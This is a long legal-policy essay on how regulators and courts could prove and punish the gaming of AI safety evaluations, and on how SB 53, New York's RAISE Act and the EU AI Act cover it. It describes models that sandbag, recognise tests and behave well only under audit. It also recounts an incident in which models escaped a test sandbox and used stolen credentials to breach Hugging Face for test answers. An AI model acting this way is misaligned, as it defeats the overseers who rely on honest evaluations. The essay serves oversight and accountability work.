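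The defence will also dispute that the new questions are equally difficult. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on an older coding test and zero on a newer one, but the newer test was also harder, so leakage may explain little of the drop. A regulator could check for this by giving both sets of questions to models trained before the first set came out. If those models do equally well on both, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the accused developer's lower score on the new set.

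#### Models that recite the test

Word-for-word recall is much stronger evidence of leakage than a gap in scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four downloadable models a few solved examples and a question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions and answers from the same tests, none of which were in the prompt. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, with their official solutions, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. In one case, ERNIE copied a typing error ("examble").

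Baidu's higher figure is hard to explain without exposure to the test. But HumanEval has been public since 2021 and is widely copied online, so the exposure could have been accidental. DeepSeek's lower figure suggests that a developer can avoid most of this exposure. A court might therefore reasonably ask what Baidu did to filter its data, though poor filtering would be evidence of carelessness at most.

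Recall can also produce false alarms. All four models "recalled" about 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, a test of sentence pairs that differ by one word, because a model given one sentence can guess the other.

In another experiment, the researchers tested two models on 89 familiar coding tasks and then on slightly altered versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Heavy practice on similar tasks could cause such a drop even if the developer never saw the test. Such practice does not so easily explain why Kimi, when the researchers asked it to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, gave four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden scoring rules.

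A court setting a fine or awarding compensation to customers would also need to know how much leakage had inflated the score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marks every leaked question wrong, which cuts ERNIE's average over 20 tests from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first to last of the four models. This method would overstate damages, because a model that had not seen the leaked questions would still have got some of them right. Testing the model on new questions would give a fairer figure.

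### Behaviour in tests and in use

New questions are little help against a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because it may recognise the new test too. Differential testing addresses this by comparing a product's behaviour under test conditions with its behaviour in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues measure the same kind of gap as Ferrara does, and they prove that an average score cannot reveal it. For example, one model might refuse every dangerous request in a test and none in use, while another refuses half in both settings. If half the sample comes from each setting, both models have an average refusal rate of 50%.

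A difference between a model's behavior in tests and in use can make a safety claim false. In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and its developer claims that the rate in use is below 10%. If the rate in use is 20 percentage points higher than in tests, it is 25%. The paper calls a claim "undetermined" when an auditor cannot measure this difference. A regulator could adopt that category, since it is more accurate than a pass and involves no accusation.

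More tests of the usual kind do not help to prove gaming. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding model that has a 50% chance of being malicious, where a malicious model would write insecure code 1% of the time. If the model passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is malicious falls below 1 in 20,000. But if a malicious model could recognise every test and behave well in it, it would pass them all, and the chance would still be 50%.

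Current models have some ability to tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that can spot a test doesn't necessarily act on it, so these scores show only an opportunity for gaming. The results also depended on which model had written the real conversations, which explained about 11% of the variation, so a defence lawyer would want to know where the regulator got its comparison material.

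The developer can start with an easy check, comparing how often a model mentions being tested during safety evaluations and during live use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for a model called Beam. The rates were similar, except in a test of attempts to trick the model past its safeguards. Like Meta's counts for Muse Spark, these are lower bounds.

A model may score better in testing than in real use for innocent reasons, such as harder requests in real use or a grader who marks test responses more generously. Using the same requests and hiding the setting from the grader would remove both causes. A regulator that compares the two settings only before release can also miss a later change. Kovařík and colleagues mention HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and started rejecting them months later, after a software update.

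### Looking for hidden ability

Sandbagging is harder to prove than an inflated score because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, nobody may know the model's true ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well experts could detect it. Researchers from UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which scored below their true ability on at least one test. The other three did not sandbag, but two had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, and the third was a small model padded to look larger. The second team had to identify the models that were sandbagging.

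After 160 hours of work, the detectors had classified only one of the five models correctly, a sandbagger. They accused all three honest models and cleared the other sandbagger as the only model fit for release. Given another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they caught the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one honest model, but dropped their correct suspicion of the first sandbagger. They ended with two of five correct, slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

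Reading the models' answers misled the detection team more than it helped. The mistakes of the sandbagger they missed looked like ordinary mistakes, while an AI assistant found one honest model suspicious partly because its score was so close to 50%. The team also tried to raise the models' scores with prompts ranging from worked examples to Bible verses, but honest models often improved as much as the sandbaggers. Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, correctly identified one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

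The best method was to train a model briefly on one correct answer from the test. This restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, although the team ran out of time to try it on one of them during the game. It also raised some honest models' scores, in one case by 10 points on a set of science questions. On the hacking test where one sandbagger had hidden 13 points of ability, training raised its score by about 35. A rise after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging or measure how much ability it hid.

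All three innocent developers would have been under suspicion after the first round. This matters a great deal in a prosecution but hardly at all for a decision about release, because a regulator can retrain the model, measure what it can do and set the safeguards accordingly without deciding whether anyone hid anything.

Taylor and colleagues used only ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team to detect sandbagging, so they could not estimate how often the detection methods fail in general. They also trained the sandbagging models directly to underperform. This is closer to what a dishonest developer would do than to a model learning to underperform without being deliberately trained to, so the results are particularly relevant to deliberate gaming.

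#### Later methods

Retraining on a few correct answers is still the most widely used method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports an alternative that works as well without retraining but needs an honest version of the model for comparison. Outside the laboratory, a tester usually doesn't have one, though the developer might if it kept copies from earlier in training.

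Asking a model whether it sandbagged is no substitute for other evidence. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested ordinary models with 11 questions about sandbagging. One version of Meta's Llama falsely confessed in response to three of them, and a smaller version did so in response to six.

Statistical checks look more promising. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for models that failed easy questions but passed difficult ones, a pattern that can also indicate cheating in human exams. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout a safety test or only in parts of it. The check flagged at least 80% of the runs with selective extra caution, but only 35% of those with uniform extra caution. Comparing a model with its own earlier results caught most of the others. However, the researchers only instructed the models to behave this way, and a developer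 that trained its model to evade the check might well succeed.

The check's false-alarm rate is set at 10%, which is fine for deciding whom to investigate but far too high for deciding who is guilty. Suppose developers gamed a test with 50 of 1,000 models, and the check flags 90% of those. It would flag 45 of the 50, but also 95 of the other 950, so about two-thirds of the flagged models would come from developers who had done nothing wrong.

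### How much access does an auditor need?

How gaming can be proved depends on what the auditor is trying to show. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, late November 2026) compared automated auditors that had different amounts of computing capacity, question-and-answer data, and access to a model's internal workings.

One task was to measure how differently a model treated two groups of people. More data and computing capacity helped most, and internal access added little. A gap between a model's behavior in tests and in ordinary use is also a difference between two averages, so a regulator could probably measure it with enough questions and an ordinary customer account.

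In another task, the auditor had to catch a developer that answered some questions with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final answers did no better than chance, no matter how many answers they saw. Seeing all the internal layers raised the average score from 0.50 to about 0.69, on the same scale as before. Seeing the layers helped because it is harder to fake everything that happens inside a model than to fake its answer. That is probably true of modern language models too, although the exact figures will not carry over because the models tested were tiny and had five inputs.

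In the last task, the auditors tried to detect lies by four large language models. They scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no internal access, 0.92 with only 100 conversations and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and access to that layer. But detectors that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. An expert witness who presents such a detector in court should have to show that it works on the kind of deception alleged.

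Outside investigators may get much less than this. Goyal and colleagues note that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation in six days. The researchers could not question the main model involved.

### Records, messages and insiders

Training records can show whether a developer gamed an evaluation when scores alone cannot. A list of training files shows whether they included the test questions, and the code that rewards the model shows whether anyone treated tests differently from ordinary use.

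A record that damages a developer's case may begin with an innocent mistake. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it disclosed that a bug in its filter had left some test questions in the training data, and that retraining the model would have cost too much. OpenAI knew about the leak once it found the bug, and it dealt with this properly by telling readers and estimating the effect on its scores. A company that found the same bug and said nothing would have deliberately concealed a problem it had caused by accident.

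Internal messages are usually the best evidence of knowledge, as Mary Wilkerson's emails about salmonella were. But AI researchers' jargon can sound worse than it is. "The sandbagging model works" could come from an experiment like the auditing game, so a court would need to know which model the writer meant and whether the company released it. The date also matters, because a message written after the release does not prove what anyone knew before it.

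Whistleblowers can tell a regulator where to look. In 2014 the blood-testing company Theranos ran samples from an official accuracy check on both its own devices and ordinary commercial machines. The results differed, and Theranos reported those from the commercial machines. Nobody could have discovered this from the reported figures, but an employee, Tyler Shultz, wrote to New York State's health department about the practice. The company maintained that its unusual technology could not be checked in the normal way.

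Insiders can be wrong, hold a grudge or hope for a reward. Yann LeCun's remark that Meta had "fudged" the Llama 4 results is a good lead, but he was leaving the company, and a different team had built the models, so a court would want to hear how he knew.

### Who should bear the risk of uncertain proof?

The regulator has the burden of proof, so it normally loses if the evidence does not settle who was at fault. In a gaming case, this would reward a developer for having no records, since records may be the only evidence that distinguishes fraud from an accident.

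In federal civil cases, a judge who finds that a party destroyed electronic evidence to keep it from the other side may presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party. Carelessness is not enough, and the party must have had a duty to keep the evidence, which often arises only when it expects a lawsuit. The presumption also does not apply to a developer that never logged its training runs, because no evidence was destroyed.

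In the employment case *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), workers at a Michigan pottery claimed unpaid wages, but the company's time records did not reliably show how long they had worked. The Supreme Court held that when an employer fails to keep the records the law requires, workers need only produce enough evidence for a reasonable estimate of their hours, and the employer must then rebut that estimate or pay.

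An AI statute could work the same way. It would require developers to keep an exact copy of each tested model, an index of the training data, the reward code, the full test logs and the names of everyone who received the results. If a regulator proved a material gap and the developer could not produce these records, the court would presume that the developer had known about the gap. In the example with 1,000 questions, the regulator would have to prove the 12-point difference. A developer without these records would then have to show that it had not known about the leak.

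The presumption should depend on a proven gap rather than a detector's alarm, because a detector may flag many innocent developers. It should also apply only to the companies that train the most advanced models, since a small firm that builds an app on someone else's model has no training records to keep.

An index need not be expensive, though developers would probably complain about the cost. A 32-byte hash for each of ten billion documents takes up 320 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Hashes would match only exact copies, so the developer should also search the data for known test questions before training and keep the results. Privacy is a better objection, because a company may have a legal duty to delete a user's conversations. The statute could allow the deletion if the company recorded what it had deleted and why.

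This presumption, like a presumption of intent, should be limited to civil cases, where it could support financial penalties and orders to correct or withdraw a model. Lawmakers could also make failure to keep the records a separate offence, as the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act does for certain records. The fine would have to be substantial, because if a company were fined $100 million for gaming but only $1 million for missing records, a guilty developer would delete the records.

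## What frontier AI laws already punish

The frontier AI laws in force in December 2026 punish conduct close to gaming a safety evaluation, such as making a false statement about the results, breaking a promise about how to test, or refusing to let a regulator examine the model. None of them makes gaming an evaluation an offence in itself. These laws are in California and the European Union, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted one, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

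### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

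A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about them and how it uses outside evaluators. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part.

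"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

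SB 53's most useful provision against gaming is its ban on false statements. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

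A developer must meet both parts of that exception, so an honest but careless one is still liable. This puts SB 53 between the FDCA's no-fault misdemeanour and its felony. SB 53 would work well against a developer that avoids finding out whether its model recognises audits. Such a developer is hard to convict of the felony, but if it cancelled tests that might have disproved its assurances, it could hardly call them reasonable. A developer that tested carefully and missed the problem would not be liable.

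The civil penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The same penalty applies to a large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or fails to report an incident. The act does not make managers personally liable or provide for prison sentences.

SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause mentions only large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue could therefore lie about its model's weapons-related capabilities without risking a penalty under SB 53.

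A California Legislature committee analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to tech industry lobbying.

### How much gaming SB 53 covers

SB 53 covers an inflated score only if the score relates to catastrophic risk. If a developer trained its model on the questions in a weapons test and then advertised a 98% refusal rate, it would be misleading people about how it manages that risk. Meta's leaderboard score for Maverick measured how much people liked a chatbot, so SB 53 would not have applied even if it had been in force.

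It is less clear whether these laws punish a developer for running a safety test ten times and publishing only the best result. The published number would be true, so the attorney general would have to argue that leaving out the other nine runs made it misleading. That argument should succeed, for the same reason that the Peanut Corporation's certificates were misleading when they left out positive salmonella tests.

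A developer that trained its model to fail a biology test, and then reported that the model had little dangerous knowledge of biology, would clearly break the ban. A developer that skimped on elicitation might not, because "Our tests found no dangerous capability" is literally true even if the tests were weak. If the developer had promised in its framework to test with the best available tools, the attorney general could cite that promise. But SB 53 does not require developers to make it, so they have a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

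A developer that trained a model to behave well only during audits would commit the violation by presenting the audit results as evidence of the model's behavior in ordinary use. SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" does not count.

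This clause could apply to a model that sandbags on an ordinary biology test, because such a test isn't designed to elicit sandbagging. Meta's experiment, which warned Muse Spark that a high score would lead to a shutdown, would fall within the exception for tests that are. But the clause doesn't cover a model that its developer has trained to deceive an outside auditor, since the model isn't deceiving the developer. To penalize that developer, the attorney general would have to show that it made a misleading statement.

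SB 53 does little to preserve evidence of gamed evaluations. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The developer has no general duty to keep the tested model, the full test logs or the reward code.

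### Who can report gaming

Outsiders often can't prove fault, so enforcement depends heavily on employees' reports. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what they report. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

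Only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are covered employees. A member of the evaluation team would qualify, but an engineer who wrote code to reward good behaviour during audits might not. The San Francisco Public Press objects that this excludes thousands of low- and mid-level staff, along with freelancers, temporary workers, outside partners and board members. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

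The objection holds for contractors, who do much of the outside testing. It is weaker for employees because SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower law, which also protects other staff who report violations of the act.

Large developers must also let covered employees report problems internally and anonymously, and must share those reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except anyone accused. An executive who receives a report of sandbagging this way will find it difficult to claim they weren't told.

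### Models that escaped during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. It kept them in an isolated environment with access to one internal service that fetched software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. According to OpenAI, they reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, and they used stolen credentials and other means to get in.

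OpenAI did not have to report this to California as a critical safety incident, at least on the usual reading of SB 53. Three of the act's four categories of incident require actual harm:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or unauthorised changes to or theft of them, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
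- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

The Hugging Face attack killed or injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm.

The remaining category is deception. KQED reads its exception as covering the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is debatable, since the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. Even if the exception does not apply, the attorney general would have to show that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI and that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is strange that a company's duty to report an attack on another company depends on whether the models deceived their own developer.

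SB 53 also leaves a gap before release, when a developer could game an internal test for months before it had to publish anything. A developer must publish its test results only when it deploys a model, and letting an outsider evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A large developer also sends the state summaries of its risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months, but these are confidential.

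#### Proposed amendments

In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposed definition would have covered the Hugging Face attack but not a model that deliberately failed a biology test.

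The next month, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which asked state officials to study widening the definition of reportable incidents, placing outside evaluators inside the companies and independently checking published safety documents. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the officials' November recommendations, which were that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

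None of this has changed SB 53 yet. California passed two AI auditing laws in September, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires a developer to have an audit, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. AB 1405 bars unregistered people from carrying out certain audits from 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Moses adds that new California laws usually take effect the following January, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. A bill passed in 2027 without that vote would probably not apply until 2028.

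### The complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Both accusations concern a developer's duty to follow its own framework.

The first arose in February 2026 over a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at the time called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said the model had reached the "high" threshold but that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only for models that combined high cyber risk with an ability to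 work autonomously over long periods.

Letting developers write the rules has a weakness, because they can benefit from ambiguous wording. OpenAI could argue that its reading of an ambiguous promise was reasonable, which would be harder if the rule were clear. But a court would normally have good reason to read such a promise against the company that wrote it, especially when the public has no say in the wording. SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework and take up to 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change, so readers may not know which rules applied on the day of a release.

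The September complaint is simpler. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties. The framework has risk tiers for four dangers: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had committed to putting each new model in one of three tiers for each danger. The Midas Project found no such ratings for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI did assess the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control.

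OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular regulations. That answer doesn't explain the missing ratings. If OpenAI promised to publish a tier for each danger, an assessment under different headings may not keep that promise, and it certainly doesn't for a danger that the Preparedness Framework omits. If OpenAI promised only to assign the tiers, it may have done so privately, and the dispute would then be about what it had to publish.

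There seems to be no official finding on either complaint. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in September over incidents involving its models, and said the office was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly. Attorney General Rob Bonta said at about the same time that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). California's November lawsuit against OpenAI rests on other statutes, according to the first page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

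The two complaints concern safeguards and ratings that the Midas Project could not find. Neither alleges that OpenAI faked a test. Apparent omissions like these are probably typical of what an outsider can discover from public documents, where a missing table is much easier to spot than a false number.

### New York's RAISE Act

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators first passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed this ban and replaced most of the text with duties modelled on SB 53.

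The amended act also requires large developers to publish a framework and prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements. It therefore has roughly the same coverage of gaming, and the same gaps, as SB 53. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

New York's main addition is closer supervision. The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, to oversee large AI developers. It also requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted this difference when both acts were still bills, and the final acts keep it. A short deadline would make it harder for a company to rewrite its account of a failed test before officials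 heard about it, but only if the failure counted as an incident.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closer to regulating the test itself. It sets special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most capable models that could have a large effect across the EU. The Act presumes that a model falls in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

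The developer must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 that fills in the details of its AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign in 2025, and Meta declined.

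The code requires signatories to test models with at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which can mean adjusting computing power, giving the model tools, improving its instructions or retraining it. Their elicitation must also match what realistic attackers could do with the model. The code names sandbagging as a form of deception that testers should try to minimise. It also calls for rigorous evaluations whose results hold outside the test environment. Results from a model trained to behave well only under audit would not meet that standard.

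Safety scores inflated by leaked test questions would also fail that requirement. The rules on systemic risk still don't cover an ordinary leaderboard like LMArena, because a popularity score is not a safety evaluation. But the European rules are clearly better than SB 53 on weak elicitation, because a developer can't comply with them merely by promising very little.

#### Powers to inspect and fine

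The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The office can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's normal interface or other technical means, including source code. Source code could provide evidence of fault, which outside tests seldom do.

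The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently

- breaks the rules on general-purpose models;
- ignores a request for information, or supplies information that is incorrect, incomplete or misleading;
- refuses access for an evaluation; or
- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested.

The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

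Negligence is enough, as it effectively is under SB 53. The clause on incomplete information also covers omissions, which are hard to prosecute in America. A developer that answered a formal request for all its biology results but left out the bad ones would have supplied incomplete information, even if everything in its answer was true. The clause on access covers developers that decline to be tested, as Anthropic could in Britain. It is milder than section 351(j), under which refusing an inspection makes a drug illegal to sell.

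To use these powers, the office needs staff who can tell a weak evaluation from a strong one, and it must suspect a problem before it knows what to ask for. The clause on information covers only what a developer tells the Commission in response to a request, so it does not cover a misleading blog post. To penalize a developer over such a post, the Commission would have to show that the underlying evaluation broke the rules.

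### Would the fines deter anyone?

A simple test can show whether a penalty is large enough. Let G be what a company gains by gaming an evaluation, F the fine and p the chance that a regulator detects the gaming, proves it and collects the fine. A company that cares only about money will be deterred if

p × F > G.

Suppose a company would gain $50 million by releasing its model without expensive safeguards, and has a 20% chance of being fined for it. To deter the company, the fine must exceed $50 million / 0.2 = $250 million. A $50 million gain is a reasonable assumption, since it is a tenth of the revenue above which California classifies a developer as large.

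The statutory maxima compare with that figure as follows.

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it would deter if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $200,000 |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $200,000, then $600,000 |
| EU AI Act, turnover of €500 million | €15 million | €3 million |
| EU AI Act, turnover of €100 billion | €3 billion | €600 million |

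A single SB 53 penalty would not deter this company even if it were certain to be caught, because it would pay $1 million and keep $49 million. The attorney general would need to prove more than 250 violations to deter it. SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations, and a court might count each false statement or missing document separately, but the total is unlikely to reach 250. If each rating the Midas Project found missing were a separate violation, three releases with four ratings each would make 12 violations, with a maximum penalty of $12 million.

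The European fine passes the test only for companies with turnover above about $8.3 billion, because 3% of their turnover exceeds $250 million. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $6 billion, and even a 1% chance of paying that would outweigh a $50 million gain. A new company with a powerful model and little revenue faces a maximum fine of only €15 million, although its model may be just as dangerous.

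These are maximum fines, and regulators seldom impose the maximum for a first offence. The 20% value for p is also a guess. It may be too high for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, given how badly the expert team did at finding sandbaggers in the auditing game. If p were 5%, the necessary fine would rise to $1 billion.

Companies care about more than fines. A developer found to have lied about a weapons test could lose customers, staff and government contracts, and face lawsuits under other laws. SB 53's supporters can also fairly say that punishment was not its main purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, by trusting companies to manage their risks while letting government bodies check their claims. But a law that relies on companies for evidence especially needs to deter them from faking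 it, because if the tests are gamed, legislators will base the next law on false results.

Legislatures could improve deterrence by tying the maximum fine to the company's gain. The general federal fines statute already allows a fine of twice the gain for crimes, but that deters a company only if its chance of paying is above 50%. At a 20% chance, the fine would have to be more than five times the gain. Courts would find it difficult to calculate what a company gained from one dishonest test, so a percentage of turnover is probably more practical. A legislature could also set a fixed minimum for the cap, much higher than €15 million, so that the cap worked for companies with a dangerous model and few customers.

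### Bans on sale

Taking a model off the market can cost its developer more than a fine. If the model earns $5 million in profit a day, a 50-day ban costs $250 million. If the company in the example has a 20% chance of being caught, a ban of more than 50 days would deter it. The cost of a ban grows with the model's success, unlike a fixed fine, and nobody has to calculate it in advance. The cost may be higher if customers move to a competitor and stay.

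SB 53 gives California no power to ban a model's release, and New York dropped its ban when it amended the RAISE Act. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The main federal bills would also let the government block dangerous models.

California's November recommendations include a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. That would be valuable if a model were attacking computers or had escaped control, but it is badly suited to punishing deception, because a developer may have gamed a test months ago without causing an emergency. If officials could act only when a model was about to cause harm, a developer would face no penalty for lying about a model whose dangers had not yet appeared.

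A ban also hurts customers who did nothing wrong, as withdrawing 100 drugs after the Cetero fraud might have done. Regulators will be more reluctant to withdraw a model that has more customers, so the threat of a ban may be least credible against the most successful companies.

A regulator could avoid much of this harm by blocking the developer's next release instead. Existing customers would keep the current model, with extra safeguards if necessary, while the developer repeated the disputed evaluation under outside supervision. The delay would still set the developer back against competitors, and unlike a recall, it would also be effective against a developer whose models people download. This would work only if the current model was safe enough to stay in use, which a gamed evaluation leaves in doubt. If the model may help people make weapons, it would be better to order it withdrawn until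 it is retested.

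## Claims by customers, investors, governments and injured people

Delaying a developer's next model does not help people who relied on a gamed test or were hurt by the tested model. They would have to use general law on deception and injury, which applies to AI companies as it does to other businesses. Under American law, customers, investors, governments and injured people must prove different things.

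| Who claims | Main law | Developer's state of mind | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state or federal agency, for the public | Unfair and deceptive practices | Usually irrelevant | The statement was likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them |
| Investors | Securities fraud | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | The truth cost them money when it came out |
| The government as a buyer | False Claims Act | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or recklessness | The lie mattered to the decision to pay |
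| Business customers | Contract | Irrelevant unless the contract says otherwise | A broken promise cost them money |
| Injured people | Negligence | Carelessness | The carelessness caused the injury |
| Injured people | Product liability | Often irrelevant | A defect caused the injury |

### Misleading the public

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, treats a claim as deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead reasonable consumers. Most states have similar laws.

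In 2025 the FTC brought a small case against Workado over conduct that closely resembles benchmark gaming. Workado advertised a tool that it said could tell with 98% accuracy whether an AI had written a text. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained only on academic writing and was right just 53% of the time on ordinary text, barely better than chance. Workado settled and agreed to stop making accuracy claims without evidence.

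Meta might have been open to the same charge for advertising the Maverick score. The FTC has long held that small print does not excuse a misleading headline, so the word "experimental" would not necessarily have protected Meta. But Maverick was free to download, so most users lost little money.

Honest competitors may have lost more, and a federal law called the Lanham Act lets them sue over false advertising. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed the juice maker POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that was 0.3% pomegranate juice and 0.2% blueberry juice, even though the FDA also regulates juice labels. (A jury later found for Coca-Cola.)

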